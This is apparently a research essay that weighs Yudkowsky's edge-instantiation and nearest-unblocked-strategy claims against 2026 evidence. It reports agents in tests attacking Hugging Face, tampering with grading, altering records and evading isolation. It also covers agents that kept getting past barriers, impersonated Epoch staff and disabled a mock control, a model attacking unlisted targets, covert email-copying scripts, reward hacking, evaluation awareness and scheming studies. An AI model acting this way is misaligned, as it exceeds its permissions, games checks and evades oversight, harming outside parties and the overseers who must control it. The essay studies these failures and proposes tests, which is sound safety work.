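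Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale training on example answers, whereas the model in Anthropic's experiment learned from its own attempts. When they moved closer to Anthropic's method by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in another model. Inoculation in Anthropic's setting may therefore leave less misalignment than these experiments suggest, but it could still leave some.

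A model may also behave better because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* in September 2025. They trained o3 to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. On 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, o3's reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this knowledge itself reduced covert actions. Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that it explained part of the fall, so the result may reflect generalization, concealment or both.

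METR warns that training a model against a cheating detector can teach it to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating. METR suggests using such detectors to find flaws in the scoring system and then fixing them. Fixing a flaw removes one opportunity to cheat but doesn't show what the model would do if it had another.

### Does a patch survive an increase in capability?

At current levels of capability, patches work better than the heroin story suggests. Not every correction is followed by a close variant of the misbehaviour, and broad training can reduce a misbehaviour in situations it never covered. Variants appeared most persistently in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the system searched for high scores, the rules left many gaps and the system was still rewarded for exploiting them. Those are roughly Yudkowsky's preconditions, so the results fit his prediction as he qualified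 it, but they count against the view that all patches fail in this way.

But they test only half of the prediction. The other half is that a patch that works today will fail when the system's policy space widens. To test that, researchers would have to patch a model, make it more capable without repeating the patch, and then look for the old behaviour and its variants. No published study appears to have followed one patched behaviour through several generations of models in this way.

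Chen and colleagues applied each method separately to the larger models, so their results show that the remedy works at more than one size, but not that a corrected model stays corrected as it improves. They say that they did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Liu and colleagues come a little closer, because they compared a model that kept learning with a frozen one that could only read the growing list of patches. The frozen model rediscovered 43% of the historical loopholes and the learning model 61%, so further optimization helped the system get past the patches, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the advantage largely disappeared in the invented sets of rules, most of which contained a single planted loophole. Size made no difference in another model family, where the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters each found about 52%.

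Anthropic's Claude 4 models hard-coded expected answers much less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Luo and colleagues later found that Claude Fable 5 often took a different shortcut, looking up the official solution in a project's version history. This may be a related behaviour that appeared after the first was patched, or an older behaviour that earlier tests gave no opportunity for. Nobody gave all the models the same tasks with the same access, so the evidence can't settle which.

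Developers can correct each new model again, so they don't rely on one patch lasting forever. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this can work over a modest range of model sizes. It requires developers to notice the misbehaviour each time and be able to retrain the model, but in Yudkowsky's story the machine eventually stops them from editing it.

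## Have the agents of 2026 already reached the threshold, and how did they behave?

Defenders of the threshold claim can discount the good behaviour of weak systems, but once a system reaches the threshold, its behaviour is evidence about their prediction. Arbital describes the threshold with a list of abilities, and AI agents had several of them by 2026.

Much of the evidence comes from one incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified security flaw to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these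 attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which advanced-agent properties do current agents have?

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists more than a dozen abilities that might make an AI powerful enough to need new safety methods or to change the course of events. The table covers the main ones.

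| Property | Meaning | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic awareness | Knowing general facts about its own situation, such as that people can switch it off | Present |
| Cross-domain consequentialism | Planning backwards from a goal through steps in different fields | Present, at least in computing |
| General learning | Learning new fields that nobody built in | Partial |
| Psychological modelling | Predicting and influencing people and other agents | Partial |
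| Cognitive uncontainability | Finding options that people did not think of | Present in computing |
| Self-improvement | Making itself or its successors more capable | Partial at most |
| Pivotal material capabilities | Building, for example, machinery that quickly copies itself | No sign of it |
| Efficiency | Making no mistakes that people could predict | Absent |

The July agents knew that they were in a test, that other agents were running alongside them, and that submitting an answer would end their run. METR (2026) also observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the news site Transformer called it remarkably aware of evaluations.

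Arbital illustrates cross-domain planning with an AI that works out how to escape onto the internet, why this would give it more computing power, and who would try to stop it. The July agents reasoned in similarly long chains. They thought they had to fool the scorer to pass. To do that, they had to learn how it worked, so they looked for records of earlier tests on other companies' systems. All these steps involved computing, but so do most of the steps in Arbital's example.

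The evidence on general learning is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives self-reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult video game to winning over 90% of runs. But when the research organization Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, it concluded that they could not yet do its jobs.

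Agents can also sometimes model minds well enough to manipulate them. In the July incident they recruited one another for risky experiments and pressured those that hesitated. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to trick a person into running malicious code. The July agents were worse at predicting their own evaluators. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they did not simply submit it, because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained it. Submitting the flags would have given them perfect scores. Instead they spent days on the problem, which an efficient agent in Arbital's sense would not have done.

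People did not foresee what the agents would do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had been "very wrong about", including the number of agents and their motive. But the investigators could follow the agents' plans after finding them, so the agents did not meet Arbital's stronger condition, in which people might not recognize a solution even after seeing it.

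OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family below its "High" threshold for self-improvement, and METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. Both judgements predate Astra.

### Can the threshold keep moving?

According to Arbital, "advanced agent" has no neat necessary-and-sufficient definition. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls a system sufficiently advanced if it is smart enough that people need to start thinking about whatever difficulty is under discussion. Someone could use this definition to make the threshold claim true whatever happens, by counting a system as sufficiently advanced only if it failed.

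An unsigned comment on Arbital's page makes a related complaint, that the author seems to equivocate between saying that researchers should focus on extremely powerful agents and saying that most of the key difficulties arise at intermediate levels, where AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

The way to stop the threshold from moving is to give each failure its own threshold, and Arbital does this in several cases:

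- Resisting an off-switch requires strategic awareness and cross-domain consequentialism.
- Nearest unblocked strategy follows from trying to rule out particular strategies "in the presence of increasingly powerful consequentialism".
- Many context disasters, in which a system behaves well while weak and badly once strong, require large gains in capability beyond the domains where people trained and checked the system.

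The edge instantiation prediction is the easiest to postpone, because the page names no particular property that a system must have before it applies. Defenders have the least room to postpone the prediction about nearest unblocked strategy. Agents that plan as the July agents did are fairly powerful consequentialists, at least in computing, so defenders can't fairly say that this prediction must wait for a superintelligence.

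The off-switch prediction also seems to apply to these agents already, but the July incident was a poor test of it. Some agents deliberately risked ending their own runs, which looks like the opposite of self-preservation, but many of them believed they had already lost any chance of passing, and the experiments served a goal they shared with the other agents. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not determine, so they may have had no opportunity to resist.

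### Are the failures still correctable?

The threshold claim is about failures that people cannot undo. Agents could cross the threshold for the first relevant failures years before they cross the one for irreversible failures. The evidence from 2026 suggests that they have crossed only the first threshold.

In the cases with a known outcome, people eventually regained control. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

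The July response was much slower. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. Russell argued in November that significant losses of control were already happening, because the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as the inability of people to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did stop the July agents, but a six-day delay is hard to call reliable control.

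METR judged in June that limited capability did more than good alignment to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. If so, the absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is weak evidence about whether a stronger system would cause one.

Unlike Arbital, two recent forecasts put dates on the later threshold. In September, Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar behaviour and greater ability could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. Cotra wrote in late August that agents would probably be able to establish a hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months, and that this could plausibly lead to a takeover. A reader of her essay replied that most routes to a takeover, such as a robot coup, would not exist that soon. Both forecasts mainly concern what agents could do and leave open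 whether they would do it.

### How can researchers tell why an agent misbehaved?

At least four explanations are available for an incident:

- Extreme solution. The agent pursued its score by means that its makers would never have accepted, as edge instantiation predicts.
- Forbidden route. A rule or barrier closed one route, and the agent took a similar one, as nearest unblocked strategy predicts.
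- Imitation. The agent did what people in its training data do in similar situations.
- Bad test. The set-up invited the misbehaviour, which would disappear if someone fixed it.

These explanations overlap, since people who cheat also want high scores. Researchers can distinguish them when an agent's conduct looks human but doesn't improve its score, or when an agent misbehaves despite having a clear and workable alternative.

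METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can distort a measurement of capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
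|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. They also make it hard to plot cheating against capability the way Fermi plotted neutron counts against the size of his pile. Fermi could count layers of graphite without knowing how many neutrons they would produce, but Sol's capability can't be measured separately from its cheating, because the result changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the cheating is treated.

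Sol's cheating fits the first explanation fairly well, since Sol obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers. Flaws in the tests contributed, because METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in them. But the definition also includes using strategies that the task disallows, and a bug can't explain why a model ignores a rule. METR also says that prompt wording can affect how often models cheat.

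METR was reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. These reactions are consistent because METR treats open misbehaviour as good news about catastrophic risk. But Sol's cheating and a later model's honesty can't both count as evidence for the threshold claim, because opposite results can't support the same claim.

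### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI told the July agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks cannot be solved that way, which the benchmark's makers did not intend. Agents given these tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the shared message board.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Their AI assistants classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The categories overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully:

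| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents' goal fits edge instantiation. They broke into an outside company's systems to get a pass mark, and most had recognized that this was outside their task. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one agent had reached infrastructure linked to the benchmark, which suggests that it was still pursuing its assignment after leaving the test environment. A reader of Cotra's essay suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, and that the system was just trying very hard to complete the task. Edge instantiation predicts this behavior,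 so the reader's description is not a milder alternative to it.

The incident is unusually relevant to nearest unblocked strategy because the agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they got their flags. Without that belief, they would probably have submitted the flags they had derived and stopped at ordinary reward hacking. The supposed check acted like a patch that closed the easiest way to cheat, so the agents looked for ways to use the same flags while appearing to have earned them honestly. They tried to substitute easier targets, alter their own records and tamper with the grading. These plans were much more harmful than the original cheat.

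OpenAI had also removed an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the system agents had used to communicate. New agents had built another board by 8 July. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI was fixing a different security weakness, and the same kind of route may still have been open to the agents.

Imitation of humans explains the agents' teamwork better than the goal of a high score does. Agents were very excited to discover other agents, and they pressured one another into sacrifices "in a very human way", as Cotra puts it. A system that maximized only its own score would have little reason to help strangers. But many agents thought their own score was already lost, and others weighed the risk to themselves. One abandoned a risky experiment because the danger to its own result outweighed the likely benefit. The cooperation may also have come from training, since an OpenAI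 researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

There is also a substantial case that the test was bad. Many tasks were impossible, the isolation failed, and OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. They would have removed the agents' opportunity to attack, but not necessarily their inclination to do so. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

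The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attackers ran on the same model. They warn that it often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for studies of whether particular training runs had reinforced it. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. If cheating through them had earned reward, that would link the July attack to optimization much more directly.

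### What happened when testers blocked one route after another?

The research company Trajectory Labs accidentally produced a closer match to Yudkowsky's story while testing whether agents would take unauthorized actions when a task was impossible. It asked them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, they made 36,411 requests in three hours and sent 487 messages, posing as Epoch employees in some of them.

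The testers then tried to keep the agents away from the site:

| Measure | What some agents did next |
|---|---|
| Moved the test to a local copy of the site | Recognized the copy and reached the real site |
| Blocked the route they had used | Found another |
| Prevented direct connections | Obtained public pages through an outside service |
| Removed network access altogether | Tried to disable a mock control, and succeeded in all three complete runs |

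When a barrier blocked the agents, they kept pursuing the same goal by a similar route, as the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy predicts. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data, so the barriers and the site's own security limited the damage.

The prompt makes this weaker evidence about how agents behave by default. In *ImpossibleBench*, a strict instruction to stop had almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short exercises. Trajectory Labs gave the opposite instruction and made honest success impossible, so the agents were partly following orders when they persisted. But nobody had told them to pose as employees. They may have taken that idea from human fraud, chosen it because it might work, or both. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI did not verify this. Trajectory Labs also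 admitted to failings in its own procedures.

### Do newer models stay within their limits better?

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. Before its release, AISI tested it for unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. The tests were simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports such attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.

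Astra sometimes noted that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it, much as a business looks for a gap in a regulation. But gaps in the wording can't explain every case. In some tests the instructions excluded every target that was not on a list, and Astra still attacked unlisted targets. AISI cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation.

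OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports the opposite trend, with Astra better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. The evidence in OpenAI's system card includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Luo and colleagues also found an improvement in their audit, where Sol committed violations on difficult software problems and Astra committed none. All of these results could be correct, because everyday coding offers few reasons to attack another organization's software. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from such ordinary tasks.

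OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse by the company's own standards, and in late September OpenAI shelved its planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on telling users what it had done. In some tests it continued without asking permission.

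Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. Jain described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and respecting limits. If developers reward completion and the reward doesn't fully count violations, finishing tasks and respecting limits may compete in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires. That would support the graded claim. But the press accounts give no violation rates, and OpenAI has not yet found what caused the decline. A flaw in one training run could explain it as well as a general trade-off.

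### What about incidents outside any experiment?

Some of the agents in these cases were not taking an unusual test. On 30 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents had apparently used aggressive methods to collect information from government websites. Two hacking attempts failed, and the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

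These methods seem too forceful for finding public information, which fits edge instantiation. But the researchers worked from traces in a web archive and a scanning service, which don't show the full instructions behind the activity. A user may have asked an agent to be persistent, or the agent may have copied a common human technique for collecting data.

In other incidents, the agents may not have known that they were doing harm. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes models that broke through their isolation from models that had internet access because of a configuration error and were told by testers that they were in a simulation. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional has followed its instructions. Such an incident shows that the test was badly designed, and it is little evidence for either of Yudkowsky's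 claims.

A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits none of the four explanations well. Hindustan Times reports that after its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. The scripts had no obvious connection to a score. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a patch may have created an unrelated misbehaviour, whereas nearest unblocked strategy predicts a close variant of the old one.

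People can also suspect superintelligence without good evidence. After a series of outages in November, the US Secretary of Homeland Security passed on an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence had caused them. According to IBTimes UK, investigators instead linked one outage to a router installation, and the companies involved blamed a software bug and a network capacity problem.

### How much does ordinary use count against the claims?

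These incidents are a tiny fraction of what AI agents do. In another edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. He also links to data showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. If current agents attacked other systems whenever they could, people would presumably have noticed far more damage.

However, the known incidents are an undercount. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*. These episodes are not confirmed attacks, and some may be harmless. Many businesses also lack the monitoring to detect misconduct by their own agents (ITPro, *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their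 own AI*).

A clean record over many tasks doesn't rule out serious incidents. If a company examines 54,000 independent tasks with perfect detection and finds no violations, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would still produce about 56 violations a day. The calculation also applies only to tasks like those examined. A security expert interviewed by ITPro considers secret misconduct unlikely during a back-and-forth chat, but expects the risk to rise dramatically when people give an agent a long, difficult task and leave it unattended.

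The rate also depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in July, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Among the agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack. The 3.5% figure is a better estimate of how often an agent in that test would take part. The 90% figure better describes how agents behaved once they had the opportunity and others encouraged them.

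An agent has little to gain from misconduct in an uneventful chat or a coding task it can easily complete honestly, so good behaviour there is about as likely whether the claims are true or false. This good behaviour does count against the idea that current agents look for extreme plans regardless of the task. But total usage figures don't show how often an agent sees that a harmful plan would raise its score and still doesn't pursue it.

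## Which results would count against the claims?

Ordinary use seldom shows whether an agent passed up a harmful plan that would have raised its score. Researchers can set up tests where such a plan is available and state in advance which results would count against each reading of the claims.

### Five tests

| Test | What researchers would measure | Result against the claims | Result in favour | Possible now? |
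|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | How often models of different sizes, with identical training, use a shortcut that all of them can find | Use falls steadily with size, even where honest success is hard | Use rises with size, and the true result gets worse | Yes, for sizes that researchers can afford to train |
| 2. Correction | Whether training against one misbehaviour removes its untested neighbours, and whether they stay away in a stronger successor | The neighbours disappear and don't come back | The neighbours persist, or return as the policy space widens | First half yes, second half mostly inside AI companies |
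| 3. Run-time search | The true quality of one model's best-scoring answer as it makes more attempts or reasons for longer | The gap between proxy and true quality stays level or narrows | True quality falls while the proxy score rises | Yes, cheaply |
| 4. Superhuman system | Whether people accept the solutions of a system far above human level in a rich, imperfectly specified domain | They recognize nearly all of them as what they meant | They regularly reject them | No |
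| 5. Internals | Whether the network contains a process that compares plans by how well they will score | Reliable tools find none | Tools find one, and altering it changes which shortcuts the model takes | Not reliably |

The next table shows how much each result would count. A weak result has a likelihood ratio below 3, a moderate one between 3 and 10, and a strong one above 10. These are rough judgements about a single well-run study, and several independent studies would count for more.

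| Test | Graded claim | Threshold claim | Design warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Rules out a steady fall: moderate against, weak in favour | Rules out nothing | Rules out nothing |
| 2. Correction | Rules out lasting removal: moderate both ways | Rules out nothing unless the successor is past the threshold | Moderate both ways, if the system maximizes a simple measure |
| 3. Run-time search | Rules out a level gap: moderate against, moderate in favour if true quality falls | Rules out nothing | Weak both ways |
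| 4. Superhuman system | Strong both ways | Strong both ways, if the system is past a level named beforehand | Moderate both ways, if the system maximizes a simple measure |
| 5. Internals | Weak against, moderate in favour | Weak both ways | A null result means that the warning doesn't apply to that system |

Training every model identically is the hard part of the capability test. The experiment with medical questions came close, but it found similar rates at every size, not the rise that the graded claim predicts or the fall that it rules out. Researchers also need to confirm that every model can use the shortcut, for instance by pointing it out to them.

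In the run-time test, a widening gap alone is weak support for the graded claim, because with some proxies the gap widens even though harder search is entirely beneficial. A fall in true quality, like the one Gao and colleagues found, is better evidence. A model might also use extra computation to check its plan against what the user meant, rather than to raise the proxy score. Researchers should therefore test longer reasoning separately from picking the best-scoring of many answers, which by definition optimizes the proxy score.

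### What makes the other three tests so hard?

In the correction test, it isn't obvious what counts as a successor. Companies usually train a new model instead of enlarging the corrected one, so the new model doesn't directly inherit the correction. Researchers could put the corrected model through more reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, give it more tools, or repeat the same correction on a larger model. The first two options are closer to Yudkowsky's story, which follows a single system.

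The neighbours also have to be chosen by people who take no part in designing the correction. If the designers know the list, they may train against everything on it, leaving no untrained neighbours for the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to evidence that good behaviours go together in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a language model switches easily between personas and may state a principle in one setting and break it in another. Their example is ChatGPT, which says that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourages such delusions.

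*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation* (2026) supports this point with a small experiment in which several models talked with simulated users who had delusions. When the experimenter told a model to be honest, it challenged the user but drifted back to agreeing within a few turns. The same model correctly criticized the user's claims when it saw them outside the conversation. A test that ended after the first honest reply would have made the correction look successful. However, most of these trials used only one model, and a prompt is a weaker correction than training.

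The superhuman test needs a domain that nobody can fully specify, which rules out chess. It also needs a careful definition of "normal", because a strong system may use a new method to achieve exactly what its users wanted, which is not edge instantiation, or cause harm by a method that looks routine. Judges should therefore assess both the plans and their results, after the consequences have had time to appear. If developers train the system to satisfy these judges, the judges' approval becomes another proxy.

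Even near-perfect behaviour may not satisfy the claims' defenders. In "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Even a superintelligence with nearly all human values might produce a bad future if it lacked only a preference for novelty. This is a reason to look hardest at whatever the proxy leaves out, because an average over many ordinary tasks could hide one omission. But the argument can't be used to dismiss every good result, because then no test outcome would count against the claims.

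A partial test is possible today. Novices could ask a model for work they can't judge, such as a contract or a security system, and experts could then check whether the work does what the novices wanted. The model would be stronger than the novices but not the experts, so extending the result to a superhuman system would still require an assumption linking the two kinds of system.

In the test of internals, researchers may find no search only because their tools are too poor to detect one. They would first have to show that the tools detect a search in networks built to contain one. Even then, they might look in the wrong place, since according to Arbital, selecting actions for their consequences can be a property of many internal processes and need not be the main loop of the whole AI. The search can also lie outside the network. Training selects whatever earns reward, and an outer program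 can make a model revise its code until it passes more tests. A null result would therefore count only against the version of the claims in which the model itself searches for the best-scoring plan.

### What have people said would change their minds?

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, addressed this question for scheming in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025). Scheming is a different failure from the two considered here. A scheming AI pretends to share its makers' aims in order to gain power later, while edge instantiation requires no pretence. Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, and he asked how far that estimate was likely to move before such AIs arrived.

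Suppose a person thinks a claim is 25% likely to be true and sees a one in three chance of a result that would raise that estimate to 60%. By conservation of expected evidence, the other result must lower it to 7.5%. Writing down both possible estimates would show other people how much the evidence would change that person's mind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, hopes that clearer theoretical arguments will leave researchers better placed to do such experiments. Some people have already revised their estimates:

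- Another researcher lowered an estimate for scheming from about 25% to about 15%, partly because the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 showed no scheming in ordinary training. The researcher also gave probabilities for the results of several experiments that nobody had yet run. A critic then cited an OpenAI research model that reasoned at length about how to get reward, and the researcher limited the claim to training tasks that don't invite such behaviour.
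- *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowers the probability of one threat from 5–10% to 1–5%. The threat was that a model trained purely to predict would turn into an agent, and much larger models have so far remained predictors. Its author had never expected most of the difficulty to come from there, however, so the main worry survives almost intact.

In "Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with a deep wish to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in typical cases, so people need to look at edge cases to tell which kind they have. They find the edge cases worrying, but they don't say how many reassuring ones would lower their confidence, or by how much.

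In an online argument about GPT-4, one critic of MIRI predicted more specifically that large language models would generalize from their training roughly as a naive observer would expect, so edge instantiation would not be a big problem. The critic offered to bet on further experiments. The defender expected AI to look great until it failed catastrophically, but agreed that if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, that would count in the critic's favour. This is a real test, but it is little use to anyone who has to decide this year whether to build a stronger system.

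Barnett would be impressed by new predictions that came true before any catastrophe. He and his colleagues also predict that "you do get what you train for." They argue that training can adjust every parameter of a neural network, while evolution could shape a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. They compare training an AI to raising a child in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral. The child will very probably come to think so too.

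Models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, which is some evidence against that prediction because nothing in the code called for it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that these models learned from bad examples, and that good examples would generalize just as widely. The correction test would check this. Lasting failures would be evidence against their view, and lasting successes would be equally strong evidence against the graded claim.

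*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* makes a similar prediction about optimization pressure. According to the classic story, optimizing an AI on a proxy makes it value things that people don't. The post argues that as developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning, models have become smarter but are still nice and somewhat naive. It invites counter-evidence, and a clear case would be a series of models that follow their users' intentions less as reinforcement learning increases and everything else stays fixed. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example, but nobody has established its cause.

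In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope puts the probability of doom at around 5%, but he doesn't give a condition of this kind. An observation would raise that estimate to about 34% if it were ten times as likely when doom is coming as when it isn't. Two people with the same estimate may disagree about which observation would do this, so nobody can work out what to test from the estimate alone.

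### What if the model recognizes the test?

A model may avoid a shortcut because the situation looks like a test. This could especially distort the capability and correction tests. If stronger models recognize tests more often, cheating will appear to fall as capability rises, even if nothing else about the models has changed.

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, treats evaluation awareness as a serious and growing obstacle. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which took part in the o3 experiment on covert actions. He reports awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed awareness and decreased when they added it.

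Suppose two models cheat in 40% of the tests they don't recognize and in none of those they do. If one recognizes 2% of tests and the other 20.6%, their measured cheating rates will be about 39% and 32%. Recognition at these levels could create a modest false decline, but it couldn't easily explain the fall from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra on difficult software problems. Astra would have had to recognize almost every test in which it would otherwise have cheated.

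Models may recognize tests more often than reported, because they can do so without writing it down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Claude Mythos Preview behaving as if it recognized a test, though its written reasoning showed no sign of this. In the 32,000 runs with six models covered by *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, test-like cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested.

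In November 2026, *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* challenged the idea that frontier models are good at recognizing tests. Its author had spent six months building tests for misbehaviour full time, and had begun by trying to make them realistic. The work produced several surprises:

- Models cheated in set-ups that a person would find absurdly obvious, such as an answer key left in the working folder with signs that it was off limits.
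- Making the tasks more realistic did little to increase cheating.
- In a few small experiments, adding obvious clues that the task was a test did nothing to reduce it.
- When the team asked models afterwards what a task had been for, they often suggested a test of alignment. But they said the same after the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

The post concludes that the models that cheat least, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, have "evaluation paranoia", meaning that they almost always believe they are in an alignment test, whether or not they are. The post's tentative explanation is that Anthropic's training includes many traps, some of them badly designed, so models do well in training if they always suspect a trap.

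Awareness and paranoia can look the same inside a test, so researchers have to compare tests with ordinary use. A model that suspects a test in 90% of tests and 5% of real tasks distinguishes the two well, with a likelihood ratio of 18, but if the second figure were 85%, it would hardly distinguish them. Terminal-Bench is also a test, so the comparison with it suggests only that models can't distinguish a test of alignment from a test of skill, and they might still recognize real work.

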